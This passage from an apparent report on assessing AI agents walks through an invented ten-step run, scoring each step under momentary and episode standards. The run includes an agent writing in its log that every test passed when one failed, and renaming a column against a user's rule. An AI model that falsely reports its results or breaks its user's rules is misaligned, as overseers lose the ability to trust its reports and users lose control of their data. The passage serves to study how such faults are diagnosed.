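| BixBench (scientific data analysis) | 50.1 | 53.2 |

A judge trained mostly on steps can therefore improve the results of whole runs. The comparison doesn't show whether step rewards or outcome rewards train better agents, because the agents had no further training.

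### Ten steps under both standards

In the following invented run, a user asks an agent to turn a sales file into a report and send it to the sales manager. As before, the user doesn't say whether speed or looks matter more.

| Step | What happens | Momentary standard | Record needed | Episode standard | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent chooses Alder because speed comes first | Passes | The request and the agent's reasoning | Passes | The same |
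| 2 | It writes the module with care but mishandles 29 February, and a test shows a wrong total | Passes | Its context and reasoning | Passes the pattern version, but the error lowers the policy's value | Many copies of the run |
| 3 | It writes in its log that every test passed | Fails | The test result in its context | Fails | The test result and the log |
| 4 | It rewrites the module with Birch because looks come first | Passes | The request and its reasoning at this step | Fails the pattern version | Its reasoning at steps 1 and 4, and everything in between |
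| 5 | It uses an exchange-rate service that is right 99 days in 100, but today's rate is wrong | Passes | What it knew about the service | Passes | The service's results over many days |
| 6 | It renames a column in the sales file, after the system has deleted the user's rule against this from its context | Passes | Its exact context at this step | Fails because of the memory system | The user's original message and a log of deletions |
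| 7 | It rereads the test result and repairs the date error | Passes | Its context and the repair | Passes and makes up for part of step 3 | Steps 2, 3 and 7 |
| 8 | It guesses the manager's address instead of looking it up, and is right | Fails | Evidence that it had a directory | Fails the policy version | How often such guesses are right |
| 9 | Another program reports the missing column, and the agent restores the name | Passes | The error message and the repair | Passes | Steps 6 and 9 |
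| 10 | It writes an accurate final message, but a content filter blocks it and the surrounding software prints "Task complete" | Passes | The message before filtering | Passes, and the fault lies in the software | The software's own log |

Eight of the ten outputs pass the momentary standard, for a score of 80 per cent. If the final check covers only the figures in the report, the run scores 0 because the exchange rate is wrong, even though the agent did nothing wrong in using it. With a correct rate, the run would have scored 1 despite the false log entry, the needless rewrite, the broken rule and the guessed address.

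The exchange rate was bad luck. An assessor can check this by holding the agent's choice fixed and asking how often it would have turned out well, given what the agent knew. The agent's guess at the address turned out well by luck, which doesn't make it reasonable.

The date error shows a lack of skill. An assessor can start copies of the run just before step 2 and ask them directly whether their code handles 29 February. If the copies still get it wrong, the agent lacked the ability. If they get it right, the agent had the ability but failed to use it, and the assessor should look more closely at its reasoning. Either way, a developer choosing between agents will count the lack of skill against this one, because it lowers the average result.

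The false log entry is irrational, assuming the agent was trying to keep an accurate log, because the test result was in the agent's context and reading it took no special ability. If the agent meant to deceive the user, the entry could have served its aims, and the fault would be dishonesty.

The last step of a run is easy to misread from the visible log alone. Wang and colleagues searched a set of 58 failed runs and found 26 in which a content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled those 25 runs blamed the agent in charge for 4 and another agent for 21.
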